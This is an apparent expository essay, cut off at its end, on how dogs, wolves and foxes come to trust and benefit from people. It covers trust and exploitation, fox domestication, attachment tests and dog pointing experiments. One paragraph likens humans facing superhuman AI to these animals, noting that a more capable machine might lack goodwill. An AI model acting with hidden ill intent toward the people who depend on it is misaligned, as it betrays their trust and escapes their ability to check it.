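# How less cognitively capable animals come to trust and benefit from human partners

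## What it means for a less capable animal to trust a person

A dog that watches a person point at one of two upturned cups will often walk to that cup and find food that it did not see the person hide and could otherwise have found only by luck. Dogs, horses, captive apes, working elephants and a few wild species all get meals, shelter, protection and information from people whose reasoning they cannot follow. The dog cannot work out how the person knew which cup to point at, or why the person helped. That dependence also lets people mislead it. A person can just as easily send the dog to the empty cup, and someone who means to hurt the dog can use the same call that brings it to its dinner.

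In these pairs the person is the stronger partner, with more general ability to reason, plan and model the other's mind, and the animal is the weaker one. The puzzle is how the animal benefits as often as it does when it cannot check the person's thinking, and what protects it when the person is mistaken or hostile.

### Trust, benefit and exploitation

Philosophers mostly write about trust between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives three conditions for it: whoever trusts must be vulnerable to betrayal, rely on the other to be competent, and rely on the other to be willing. An observer can see whether a dog has put itself at risk but not what it expects of a person's competence or motives, so a definition for animals has to be based on behaviour. An animal trusts a person when it acts on the person's cue, or stays within the person's power, even though the person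 could harm it.

An animal that walks to the cup is acting on a cue. A horse that stands while a farrier lifts its hoof is staying within someone's power, which shows trust only if the horse could have pulled away. Similarly, some white-faced capuchins put their fingers in a companion's mouth and leave them there. *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* treats this as a test of the bond, since it would be very risky with a stranger.

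Defining trust by behaviour alone misses the difference between trust and mere reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier separated the two by how each one fails, since a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner, while a false friend betrays. Some theorists ignore this difference and count any low-risk reliance as trust, and critics reply that such accounts no longer explain trust. The same objection applies to the behavioural definition, but for animals the drawback seems acceptable, because it is hard to say what a dog would have to do to show that it felt betrayed and not just disappointed.

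An animal benefits from a person when it has more food, safety, health or usable information than it would have without them. Zuolo, in *Cooperation with Animals?*, holds that an animal's welfare consists of its conscious experiences, and treats health and nourishment as proxies for them. That seems right, so a well-fed animal may still be badly off. An animal's trust doesn't prove that it benefits, either. As Zuolo points out, a domesticated animal may stay in a bad relationship because it never considers leaving.

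A person can exploit an animal and benefit it at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives a human example from John Locke. A ship in distress needs an anchor. Anchors usually sell for £100, but the seller knows that the captain will have to pay and asks £5,000. The captain is better off with the anchor than without it, yet Locke thought the price unjust. Comparing a deal with no deal at all therefore misses much exploitation, and it is better to compare it with a fairer deal that the two sides could have struck. By this standard, the stronger partner exploits the weaker one when it uses the relationship to gain at the weaker one's expense and leaves it worse off than a feasible fairer arrangement would. A sheepdog whose owner feeds it well but works it until it goes lame eats better than a stray, but it is worse off than it would be with an owner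 who let it rest and got the sheep in an hour later.

Zuolo doubts that tests of human exploitation apply to animals. Domesticated animals inevitably depend on people, so it makes little sense to ask whether they had decent alternatives, and it is unclear what fairness to an animal demands. Zuolo's own test is based only on welfare. Exploitation is using an animal with no regard for its welfare, cooperation is joint work that benefits the animal and suits its nature, and plain "use" lies somewhere between. On that test the sheepdog's owner probably counts as a user, which seems too lenient. A practical answer to the worry about fairness is to compare two ways people already do the same work and see which leaves the animals healthier and less fearful. What is feasible will remain a matter of judgement, because one owner might lose the farm by resting the dog while another would lose only an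 hour.

### Knowing and meaning well

A dog that follows a person's point can end up at an empty cup because the person did not know where the food was, or because they knew and pointed elsewhere on purpose. Trusting a person can therefore mean relying on their competence, that they know where the food is, or on their goodwill, that they mean well.

Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen looked at competence in a 1990 experiment with four chimpanzees. *Following the human point* (McCreary, Jones and Kuhlmeier, 2023) treats this experiment as the start of modern research on pointing. One person watched food go into one of four containers, another could not see, and the two then pointed to different containers. The chimpanzees needed more than 100 trials before they reliably preferred the person who had watched. Some researchers concluded that the chimpanzees had learned a rule about whose eyes were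 uncovered, without understanding who knew what.

The experiment in *Dog's Discrimination of Human Selfish and Generous Attitudes* compared how dogs responded when a generous or a selfish person pointed to food. In its main group, dogs reached the food on 87.5% of trials with the generous person and 69.4% with the selfish one. Across both groups, which were small, dogs refused to choose in about half of their failures with the selfish person, but in only one in 17 with the generous person. The dogs seem wary of the selfish person's motive, but they could equally have learned whose gestures tend to lead to food, and so hesitated with the other person without any notion of selfishness.

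When a dog follows a person's cue to an empty cup, it can't tell from that result whether the person was ignorant or malicious. A record of past results can reveal ignorance, because a well-meaning person who guesses between two cups will be wrong about half the time. It may not reveal malice, because a knowledgeable person with bad intentions can be right a hundred times and then wrong on the one occasion when misleading the dog benefits them. More knowledge therefore makes a well-meaning person a better guide, but it also makes an ill-intentioned person more dangerous.

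Goodwill doesn't require affection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Russell Hardin thought that trustworthy people look after another's interests because they want the relationship to continue. That would cover a farmer who keeps an ox healthy so that it can plough. But someone with this motive can neglect any interest if the other never notices, and there are many kinds of neglect that an ox wouldn't notice.

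People concerned with superhuman AI ask about these animals because humans will be the weaker partner if machines come to reason and plan better than they do. Humans could then easily find a competent partner but would still be unsure of its goodwill. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) sets out the argument that a more intelligent machine need not have better intentions.

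### Less capable at what?

People seldom trust anyone with everything. They trust a plumber with the pipes and a doctor with a rash, and competence in one is little evidence of competence in the other. "Less capable" also depends on the task. A dog is the weaker partner because it has less general ability to reason, plan and model a human mind, but it has a far better sense of smell. When working dogs find missing people or detect chemicals by scent alone, the handler follows the dog's lead.

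Bergquist and Horowitz (2026), in *From Control to Clue*, argue that research on dogs has largely overlooked this ability, so they built a scent version of the pointing gesture. They ran a three-foot cotton string from each of two cups towards the dog. The string from the cup with food smelled of treats or of the dog's owner, and the other had no added smell. The 48 dogs chose the right cup more often than chance, both with the scented string and with a pointing hand. The scent result is more striking because pet dogs see human hands every day but had probably never met a scented string laid out to guide them.

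### The object-choice task

Much of the experimental evidence on how animals use human cues comes from the object-choice task, in which a person hides food in one of two or more places, gives a cue, and lets the animal choose. McCreary and colleagues found 126 papers from 1991 to 2021 that used the task to test whether animals follow human pointing, 67 of them on dogs and other canids. *ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) ran a single version of it at 20 sites.

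1. In a warm-up, the dog learns that cups can cover food and that touching a cup counts as choosing it. To go on, it must pick the right cup on four of six recent trials in which it can see the food go under.
2. The experimenter sets up a small screen, shows the dog a treat, and puts it under one of two cups behind the screen.
3. The experimenter takes the screen away and slides both cups outwards at the same time, until they stand a metre apart.
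4. The experimenter points at the cup with food for two seconds, using the arm on the far side of the body, then lowers the arm and looks at the floor.
5. The handler lets the dog go. The dog has 25 seconds, and the first cup it touches with its snout or a front paw is its choice.
6. If it chose correctly, it eats the treat. If not, it sees the empty space under the cup and gets no second try.

Each dog did eight trials in which the experimenter first made eye contact and said its name, and eight in which the experimenter looked down and cleared their throat. Eye contact and the dog's name are ostensive cues, signals that a gesture is meant for the receiver.

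In pointing experiments, a dog might find the food by smell instead of following the hand. To prevent this, Espinosa and colleagues taped a treat inside both cups. They also ended with four trials that had clean cups and no pointing, in which the dogs scored 51%, no better than guessing. Bergquist and Horowitz doubt that this result shows much about whether the dogs could smell the food. Each dog had already been through 16 trials with a pointing hand, and it may have been waiting for someone to show it where to go. This is a good objection to the smell test, but it weakens the pointing results less, because a dog that waits for a hand is not searching by smell. Bergquist and Horowitz also cite a review of 481 studies of dog cognition, of which only 56 mentioned any control for odour.

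Handlers can also give the answer away with a glance or a shift of weight. Under the protocol, they were supposed to close their eyes while the experimenter hid the food and pointed. At 12 of the 20 sites, handlers kept their eyes open, and eight sites reported that a handler had seen where the treat went at least once. Espinosa and colleagues had expected such cues to matter little, based on earlier experiments such as *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, which included trials where the owner knew which container held the food and nobody pointed. The 51% score is some further evidence that the cues mattered little, since handlers could also have given the answer away on the trials that produced it.

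Some dogs prefer one side, so the experimenters moved the food between left and right in a preset irregular order, with no more than two trials in a row on the same side. If the food is on each side four times in eight trials, a dog that always goes left scores four. Strict alternation is a weaker safeguard. Bergquist and Horowitz used it for their four pointing trials, in which a dog that switched sides every time would have scored either four or zero. Because they varied the starting side, these dogs' scores should roughly cancel out in the average, but an individual score could be misleading.

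If an animal chooses between two cups in eight trials, seven correct choices are much stronger evidence than six that it isn't just guessing. For an animal that guesses, each trial is a coin toss, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of right and wrong. One pattern has all eight right, and eight patterns have seven right, because the single mistake can fall on any trial. A guesser therefore gets seven or more right 9 times in 256, or about 3.5%, which is below the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. There are 28 ways to make exactly two mistakes, so a guesser gets six or more right 37 times in 256, or about 14%.

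Even a score of seven out of eight is less convincing when many animals take the test. If all 455 dogs that Espinosa and colleagues analysed had been guessing, about 16 would have done at least that well by luck. Researchers therefore look mainly at the group average, where thousands of choices can reveal an effect too small to see in any one dog. With eye contact and a point, these dogs averaged 53% correct, which is reliably above chance but little more than four correct choices in eight.

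### Taming and domestication

A dog's readiness to trust people depends on its own past and its ancestors'. Taming happens within one animal's lifetime, as it gets used to people and comes to accept their care. Domestication is genetic change in a population over generations of living with people, who determine, knowingly or not, which animals breed. *The Australian dingo* uses an example from the writer Jared Diamond: Hannibal's war elephants were tamed wild animals, and Asian work elephants still are. A trainer has to start again with each elephant, because a calf does not inherit its mother's training.

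An influential older definition of domestication included the effects of an animal's own experience. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, favours a newer definition that excludes these effects because every captive animal undergoes them. The word "tame" adds to the confusion, since breeders can select for tameness. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* studies mice bred this way and distinguishes a tendency to approach people from merely not avoiding them. These mice inherit some of their tameness, though handling may add to it.

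Some definitions of domestication also include a benefit. *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* calls domestication a form of mutualism, in which both sides gain, but also defines it by human control over the other species' reproduction. A lineage can multiply under that control while its members live badly, so a claim that a particular animal benefits needs separate evidence. Domestication alone also does not explain dogs' success at choosing the right cup in the object-choice task. Dogs that have had little contact with people, such as those living in kennels, often do worse on this task, according to Bergquist and Horowitz, which suggests that each dog still has to learn something about people for itself.

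## How animals become willing to approach and depend on people

A dog has to stay near a person before it can follow their pointing hand, and most wild wolves would run away. Animals can come to tolerate people through domestication or through their own experience, especially early in life. Both have shaped pet dogs, so it is hard to tell from dogs alone how much each contributes. Researchers have learned more from foxes bred for tameness and wolves raised by hand.

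### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for calmness around people. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred those that showed less fear when someone put a hand into their cage (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). Only about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation became parents (*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*).

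Isegoria's *Everybody's An Expert* (2005) quotes Lyudmila Trut, Belyaev's co-worker, on how the team graded each fox at seven or eight months, when it reached sexual maturity. Class III foxes fled from people or bit when stroked. Class II foxes put up with petting but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for human contact that the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". This elite made up 2% of the selected foxes at that point and later about 70%, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

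The foxes inherited much of their friendliness. To test whether tame mothers made their pups tamer by raising them, researchers transplanted fetuses between tame and aggressive females. The pups took after their genetic mothers.

The founders of Belyaev's fox experiment came from fur farms, although people often describe the experiment as turning wild foxes into pets within ten generations. Lord and colleagues traced the founders to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farms had bred foxes since the 1880s. Most foxes refused to breed in captivity at first, and mothers often ate their young, so the foxes that did breed were probably calmer than average. A 1922 photograph shows a fur-farm promoter holding a fox like a pet, and in 1928 the same promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian fur industry. When researchers tested the mitochondrial DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment, all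 of them had Canadian ancestry. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm foxes as founders. The experiment therefore shows how quickly breeders can make an existing tendency common, but it is weak evidence about how long a wild species would take to become tame. When Belyaev tried this with wild river otters, few of them bred and the project ended.

Belyaev also reported floppy ears, curled tails and white patches in the tame foxes. Many domesticated species have similar traits, which biologists call the "domestication syndrome". Belyaev thought selection for tameness alone produced it. Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs in such a syndrome only if it appeared or spread when selection began, is more common in the selected animals, and correlates with tameness across individuals. None of the reported fox traits met all three conditions. White patches occurred in 12% of selected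 foxes and 1% of unselected ones, but Canadian breeders had already selected for them, and nobody has shown that the spotted foxes are tamer. Drooping ears were very rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%.

Zeder (2020) disputed this evaluation in *Straw Foxes*, while *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different cause for the shared traits. The outcome of this continuing debate matters little for trust, because both sides can accept that tameness is partly heritable. Lord and colleagues themselves describe the fox project as a powerful study of behavioural genetics.

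### How wolves became dogs

The oldest dog confirmed from its nuclear genome lived about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı, in Türkiye. Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, identified it along with a dog about 14,300 years old from Gough's Cave in England. The oldest dog previously confirmed this way was about 10,900 years old. Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, confirmed a dog about 14,200 years old from Switzerland. Several older specimens once identified as dogs, including one about 34,000 years old from Belgium, turned out to be wolves when researchers sequenced their DNA.

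Domestication must have started before the Pınarbaşı dog was born, since the eastern and western dog lineages had already separated by then. Nobody knows where it happened. Dogs are genetically closer to ancient wolves from eastern Eurasia than to those from Europe, even though the oldest confirmed dogs come from the west.

These early dogs seem to have depended on people. Marsh and colleagues measured nitrogen in the bones from Gough's Cave and found that dogs and humans there had similar diets. People at Pınarbaşı caught fish, which the dogs probably ate, and buried puppies in the same area as their own dead.

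There are two main accounts of how wolves began to approach and depend on people. In the scavenger account, wolves ate the waste around hunting camps. The bolder ones got more food and had more pups, and people later found uses for them. In the adoption account, hunter-gatherers took wolf pups from dens and raised them as pets, and the friendliest stayed and bred.

Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, rejects the idea that wolves first came to live near people by scavenging their leftovers. Fewer than 30,000 people may have lived in Europe at the height of the last Ice Age, and their small nomadic groups would have left little for wolves, which need six or seven pounds of high-protein food a day to breed successfully. Recent hunter-gatherers also take care not to waste meat or leave it for scavengers.

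Serpell's other objection depends on the difference between habituation and tameness. A habituated wolf has stopped fleeing from people because they haven't harmed it, while a tame wolf seeks people out because it has a social bond with them. Habituated wolves can be dangerous. Between 1987 and 2000, wolves in Algonquin Provincial Park in Canada attacked people five times, each time after weeks or months of taking food from campers. Ice Age parents are unlikely to have wanted such animals near their children.

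Others have doubted that natural selection could turn scavenging wolves into dogs quickly enough. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection*, tested this objection with a computer simulation. Each simulated wolf had a score for tolerance of people, and wolves with higher scores were better at getting human scraps but worse at getting wild food. When females preferred mates with a similar score, the population split into tolerant and intolerant groups in 74.2% of runs, after a median of 8,030 years. Without that preference it never split, and across a much wider range of settings it split in only 6.7% of runs. The simulation answers the objection about time, but the amount of human food was one of the settings that mattered most, which makes Serpell's point about scarce waste more important.

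The adoption account has gaps too. There is little archaeological evidence that people kept pets so early, and taming pups doesn't by itself produce a domestic animal. Aboriginal Australians regularly raised dingo pups, but most returned to the wild as adults. Serpell suggests that Ice Age hunters were able to keep grown wolves because they had more lean meat than humans can live on. People may also have kept wolves long after dogs existed, based on the bones of two wolves, between 3,000 and 5,000 years old, found on a small Baltic island. *Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island* reports that the wolves were small and ate a lot of seafood. Critics think the wolves reached the island by themselves. Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues (2026) address this argument in *Reply to Janssens and Mech*.

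Adoption seems more plausible than scavenging as the start of a working partnership, because herding and hunting with people require a bond, not just a lack of fear. Scavenging could still have contributed, but the ancient DNA can't show how much.

### The sensitive period

Adopting a wolf pup works only if people start early. Young wolves form their main social bonds during a short sensitive period, which Serpell puts at about one to three weeks of age. After that they begin to avoid unfamiliar individuals, and by five or six weeks they find it increasingly hard to bond with anyone new. People who want a wolf that reliably accepts humans therefore take the pup from its mother before three weeks, when it can barely see, and bottle-feed it. People can also tame an adult, but this takes many months, and the wolf may still fear strangers.

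Dogs have a longer sensitive period, which Freedman, King and Elliot put at roughly two and a half weeks to somewhere between nine and 13 weeks of age in *Critical Period in the Social Development of Dogs* (1961). They kept litters of cocker spaniels and beagles in fenced fields, where the mothers raised them without human contact. They took different puppies out for a week of handling at two, three, five, seven or nine weeks of age, and left a control group alone until 14 weeks. Apart from the two-week-olds, which were too immature to respond much, older puppies took longer to warm to the handler. The control puppies avoided people so strongly that they could not form normal relationships with them afterwards.

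At six weeks, a puppy can thus still easily learn that people are good company, while a wolf pup is already becoming hard to win over. Selection seems to work partly by changing this timing. Lord and colleagues note that the sensitive period also falls at a different time in Belyaev's selected foxes than in unselected ones. But breeding alone isn't enough. The dogs in the isolation experiment grew up afraid of people despite thousands of years of domestication.

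### Attachment and the secure base

An animal may tolerate everyone and still depend on someone in particular. Psychologists call such a bond attachment when the individual treats its caregiver as a secure base, from which it explores, and as a haven when it is frightened. They developed the Strange Situation test to measure this in human infants. *Using machine learning to track dogs’ exploratory behaviour* describes the usual order of events:

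1. The caregiver carries the infant into an unfamiliar room and puts it down.
2. A stranger comes in, sits quietly, talks to the caregiver, then approaches the infant with a toy.
3. The caregiver leaves for up to three minutes while the stranger stays.
4. The caregiver returns and the stranger goes.
5. Once the infant is playing again, the caregiver leaves it alone for three minutes.
6. The stranger comes back, and after a while the caregiver takes the stranger's place.

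Observers record how much the infant explores and plays, how distressed it is at each separation, and how it greets each adult. An attached infant typically explores more with the caregiver in the room and calms down when the caregiver returns.

Dogs behave much like this with their owners. Since Topál and colleagues first adapted the test for dogs in the late 1990s, several groups have found that dogs explore more when their caregiver is present and become distressed when separated from them, according to Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*. The evidence that dogs use their owner as a secure base is weaker than the evidence that they prefer their owner. The order of events is fixed and the owner is present at the start, when the room is new, so a dog might explore less later because it already knows the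 room.

It is also unclear how much contact a dog needs with a person to form the bond. In 2001 Márta Gácsi and colleagues gave dogs in Hungarian rescue centres three ten-minute sessions with a stranger and found that many then treated this person much as pet dogs treat their owners. *The Indispensable Dog*, a 2021 review, likewise says that many dogs pass the test but questions what passing it means.

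Studies of hand-raised wolves have produced conflicting results. In Budapest, each wolf pup lived at home with its own foster parent for its first two to four months. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* recounts that at 16 weeks the pups responded no differently to this person than to a stranger, whereas dogs raised the same way distinguished between the two. Topál and colleagues concluded that the ability to become attached to people evolved in dogs after domestication. But another team found that wolf pups aged three, five and seven weeks greeted their carer and a stranger differently.

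Hansen Wheat and colleagues tested hand-raised wolves at 23 weeks and reported attachment behaviour comparable to that of dogs. Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023) objected in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation”* that a few preferences don't amount to an attachment system, and that the wolves had several caregivers rather than a dedicated one. Hansen Wheat's team replied in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions within the field* that the person in the test had spent the most time with the pups, and that the wolves showed less stress when this person came back. This is good evidence that the wolves knew who their caregiver was, but weaker evidence of a secure base, which requires the wolf to explore more because the caregiver is there.

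In *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, wolves were stressed when their handler left, sought contact with the handler, and used the handler as a secure base. Most of the handlers had not raised the wolves, so the bonds had probably formed later in life. Wolves probably have the capacity for attachment to humans but need intensive human contact to develop it, and domestication probably made such bonds much easier to form.

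### Food or petting

Free-ranging dogs in India live on the streets, where they scavenge, beg, and meet people who may feed or hurt them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 103 of these dogs in *Free-ranging dogs prefer petting over food in repeated interactions with unfamiliar humans* (2017). An unfamiliar experimenter offered each dog food from the hand or on the ground, and the dogs tended to avoid the hand. Petting a dog once did not change this, but over repeated visits, petting made dogs more willing to approach and take food from the hand than extra food did.

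In other experiments, dogs responded better to food than to stroking, or showed no clear preference. In *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction*, free-ranging dogs met one person who stroked them and another who fed them. Most of the dogs accepted the stroking. When both people later stood still, 20 dogs went to the one who had fed them, 12 went to the one who had stroked them, and 14 made no choice, which is not a reliable preference. Food was clearly more effective in *Dog–Stranger Interactions Can Facilitate Canine Incursion into Wilderness*, where researchers tried to get free-ranging dogs to follow a stranger on a long walk. Dogs that the stranger stroked followed for less time than dogs that got no reward.

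These results may be compatible, because the experiments measured different things. A dog can follow a stranger for food while staying out of reach, but it can't take food from a hand without risking a blow. Petting also lets a dog learn what happens when a person touches it. Hunger matters too. *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation* describes an earlier experiment in which most owned dogs preferred food to petting, but those dogs had gone at least an hour without food and at most ten minutes without their owner.

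### Tolerance before evidence

The street dogs had some chance to learn about the experimenter before they took the food, but an animal's fear often falls before it has any such evidence. According to Scientific American, Belyaev once brought an army general to the fox farm. When a worker opened a cage, an elite female ran out and lay down beside her keeper, and the general squatted and stroked the fox's head for a long time. The fox had no previous experience of the general. It was calm because breeders had chosen calm ancestors and because the people it had already met had treated it well.

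A puppy that gentle people handle at six weeks may approach a stranger a year later. This is reasonable if most people it meets resemble the first ones, and it lets the dog learn who feeds it and who kicks it, which it could never do if it always fled. But a dog that approaches everyone can get hurt the first time it meets someone cruel.

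## How dogs use human pointing

Once a dog will approach a person, it can use the person's gestures to find things it would otherwise miss. In most experiments, dogs choose the cup a person points at more often than chance. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects how easily a person can mislead the dog. For example, a dog that treats a point as an order might walk to a cup it knows is empty.

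### Three explanations

A dog may take a point as information about where something is, as human infants seem to. According to Espinosa and colleagues, infants follow a point only if the person has first made eye contact or used high-pitched baby talk. If dogs are similar, they should follow a point after one of these cues and otherwise do no better than chance. They should also expect to find something at the place, and ignore the point when they know it is wrong.

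Alternatively, a dog may take pointing as a command to go somewhere. If so, it should go even to a cup it knows is empty, and respond more to people with authority over it. More trainable dogs should also follow pointing better. Whether eye contact should matter is less clear, since a dog might obey an order with or without it.

A dog may follow pointing because it has learned that hands predict food, much as it learns that the sound of a tin opening predicts dinner. If so, eye contact should make little difference, dogs with more experience of people should do better, and pointing should work better when the hand is close to the cup of food.

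A dog might do slightly better than chance without doing any of this, because a moving hand draws the eye and a dog that looks left is more likely to walk left. This requires no understanding and no history with people, so good evidence for any of the three explanations has to show more than this effect.

### The first experiments

From the late 1990s, several teams reported that dogs were unusually good at using human cues, including pointing, gaze and a marker next to the right container. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that dogs seemed to outperform chimpanzees, though researchers still argue about what apes can do. In one early experiment, Brian Hare and colleagues had a person stand behind the empty container and point to the other one. Dogs still went where the person pointed, so they weren't just walking up to the person.

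Soproni and colleagues found that dogs that had some practice with human pointing would follow a person's gaze to a bowl, but not a gaze aimed above it. Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, take this as a sign that dogs need a target as well as a direction.

Two later experiments tested whether ostensive cues matter. In 2012 Kaminski and colleagues compared a person who made eye contact while pointing with one who looked down at their own arm. The dogs followed the point more often than chance only when the person made eye contact. In 2015 Tauzin and colleagues found that dogs succeeded when ostensive cues came before the point but not when they came after it. Both results support the information explanation. However, clapping before the point also seemed to help in Tauzin's experiment, and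 a dog is unlikely to learn from a clap that a gesture is meant for it. The ostensive cues may simply have got the dogs' attention.

Tauzin and colleagues pointed at one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions. The dogs tended to go to where the experimenter had pointed rather than to the toy. This fits the idea that dogs treat pointing as a command to go somewhere at least as well as the idea that they treat it as information about an object.

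Other evidence on whether dogs treat pointing as a command is mixed. In some experiments, dogs followed a point to a container they knew was empty. In others, they ignored the point when they had better information, whether or not the person stayed in the room to enforce it. Dogs also follow points from young children, who have little authority over them. The command explanation therefore seems the weakest of the three, at least for pet dogs looking for food.

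### Puppies

If dogs have to learn what pointing means, very young puppies should be bad at following it. *The early ontogeny of human-dog communication* describes tests on 64 puppies in four age groups, the youngest at six weeks, just before the age at which puppies are most receptive to people. *Pointing on the Other Side* (2024) lists this study among the experiments in which dogs followed a cross-body point close to the container. It also notes that the dogs' success rose over the trials, so some of them may have been learning during the test.

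A much larger experiment avoided that problem. In 2021 Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old puppies from a service-dog breeding programme. The puppies had had little one-on-one contact with people, according to the University of Arizona. They did better than chance from the first trial and did not improve over later ones. The researchers knew each puppy's pedigree, so they also estimated heritability, the share of differences between individuals that comes from genetic differences. Their estimate was over 40% for following a point and for looking at a person who was talking to the puppy. Bray told Smithsonian Magazine that dogs are "biologically prepared for communication with humans".

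Heritability measures how much of the difference between puppies is explained by genes, not how much of a skill is inborn. If every puppy inherited the same perfect ability to follow points, the heritability would be zero, because genes would explain none of the differences between them. A figure of 40% means that breeders could probably select for better point-following, but it doesn't show that a puppy can follow points without learning.

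It is also unclear what the puppies inherited. In *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, Cimarelli and Range (2022) point out that the experimenter's finger stayed near the cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to whatever stuck out next to a cup. In a very similar task, the experimenter left a yellow block beside the correct cup. If the puppies had inherited a sensitivity to human communication, it should have shown up in both tasks, but heritability in the block task was below 20%. Cimarelli and Range suggest that the puppies may instead have differed in how long they could concentrate. The finger was slightly further from the cup than the block, and the pointing task always came later, when the puppies were more tired.

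These puppies were also used to people, since breeders had handled them from five days old and they had human contact every day. Bray's experiment is therefore good evidence that dogs follow a close, lasting point very early and without formal training, but only weak evidence that they understand it as information, because simply going toward a nearby hand would give the same result.

### Wolves raised by people

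Hand-raised wolves show what a similar animal can do without thousands of years of domestication. Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, tested wolves and dogs at three ages. In every test, a person pointed for one second and lowered their hand before the animal set off.

At eight weeks, with the finger about 30 cm from the bowl, wolves chose correctly 66% of the time and dogs 61%, which is no real difference in groups this small. But the researchers could test only nine of the 13 wolf pups, even after a second attempt a week later. Some would not stay at the starting point, and others did not go to the bowl where they had just seen the food dropped, so the nine that were tested may well have been the most cooperative.

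At four months, when the pointing finger was more than 50 cm from the bowl, seven dogs did better than chance and seven wolves did not, although the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. By adulthood, eight wolves did as well as eight dogs.

The wolves differed from the dogs most clearly in how they behaved before the experimenter pointed. At every age, they took longer to make eye contact with the experimenter and struggled more with their handler, and the youngest wolves often bit the handler. Adult wolves that looked at the experimenter sooner also chose correctly more often.

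Domestication seems to have made the skill of using human pointing appear earlier and more easily, but animals other than dogs can acquire it too. That fits learning better than a special ability to understand human gestures, since adult wolves had had years to learn that watching people is useful. Gácsi and colleagues also cite evidence that socialised fox cubs can use a simple pointing gesture whether or not their line was bred for tameness. Dogs may have an advantage mainly because they watch people calmly from an early age and so have more chances to learn.

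### Shelter dogs and street dogs

Dogs with little human contact score worse at following points, and evidence from other species also suggests that experience matters. According to *The Indispensable Dog*, many other species, wild and domesticated, can follow points after enough time around people. But in *Pointing on the Other Side*, shelter dogs did about as well as pet dogs when a standing person made a cross-body point, averaging 6.5 correct choices out of ten compared with 6.45. That comparison included only 25 dogs, and the shelter dogs may have learned enough from the people who feed them and clean their cages.

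In *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity* (2017), pups followed points the most, juveniles mostly failed to follow, and adults followed more readily if the last point had led them to food. If dogs learned to follow points only by associating hands with food, juveniles should have done better than pups, because they have had more time to learn. But people hit street dogs as well as feed them, so the juveniles may have learned to be wary. The adults' adjustment is direct evidence that past rewards affect whether a dog follows.

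### ManyDogs 1

Espinosa and colleagues designed ManyDogs 1 largely to test whether dogs follow pointing as information or by association. They fixed their methods and main analyses before collecting data at 20 sites in nine countries. Each dog saw some points with ostensive cues and some without. If a point needs ostensive cues to count as information, dogs should have performed above chance only when those cues were present.

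Of the 704 dogs tested, 235 did not finish and experimenters made errors with another 14, which left 455 for the analysis. The following table shows their results and those of the 61 dogs in an earlier pilot at a veterinary university in Vienna.

| Condition | Main experiment, correct | Pilot, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ostensive point | 53% | 60% |
| Non-ostensive point | 52% | 53% |
| Odour control, no point | 51% | 46% |

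In the main experiment, dogs reliably scored above chance whether or not the pointing came with ostensive cues, and the difference between the two conditions could easily have been due to luck. The average score was about 0.16 standard deviations above chance with the cues and 0.14 without them. In the pilot, the average score with the cues was 0.56 standard deviations above chance.

A simple model shows how rarely the dogs followed the pointing. Suppose a dog follows a fraction *f* of the points and guesses on the rest. If it is always right when it follows and right half the time when it guesses, its score is *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. A score of 53% then means that *f* is 6%, or about one point in 17. A score of 70%, as reported in several earlier experiments, means that *f* is 40%.

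Many dogs seem to have kept choosing the same side. About 78% chose one side noticeably more often than the food's position would explain. A dog's score on odd-numbered trials barely predicted its score on even-numbered ones, so there was little evidence of a stable skill. Trainability did not predict success, which is slight evidence against the command explanation.

Breed groups in ManyDogs 1 didn't differ in their use of pointing either, although *Effects of selection for cooperation and attention in dogs* (Gácsi, McGreevy and colleagues, 2009) had linked better use of pointing to breeding for work in sight of a person. The genetic analysis of ManyDogs 1 estimated heritability at close to zero, but the plausible range extended up to 49% in the ostensive condition, so it doesn't contradict the estimate from Bray's puppies. That estimate also came from comparing relatives rather than breeds.

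### Why the pilot's difference disappeared

In the pilot, dogs had beaten chance only after ostensive cues, as the information explanation predicts. Part of this result was probably luck, because the evidence for a difference between the two conditions was modest, about four to one by the researchers' calculation, and small experiments that happen to find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

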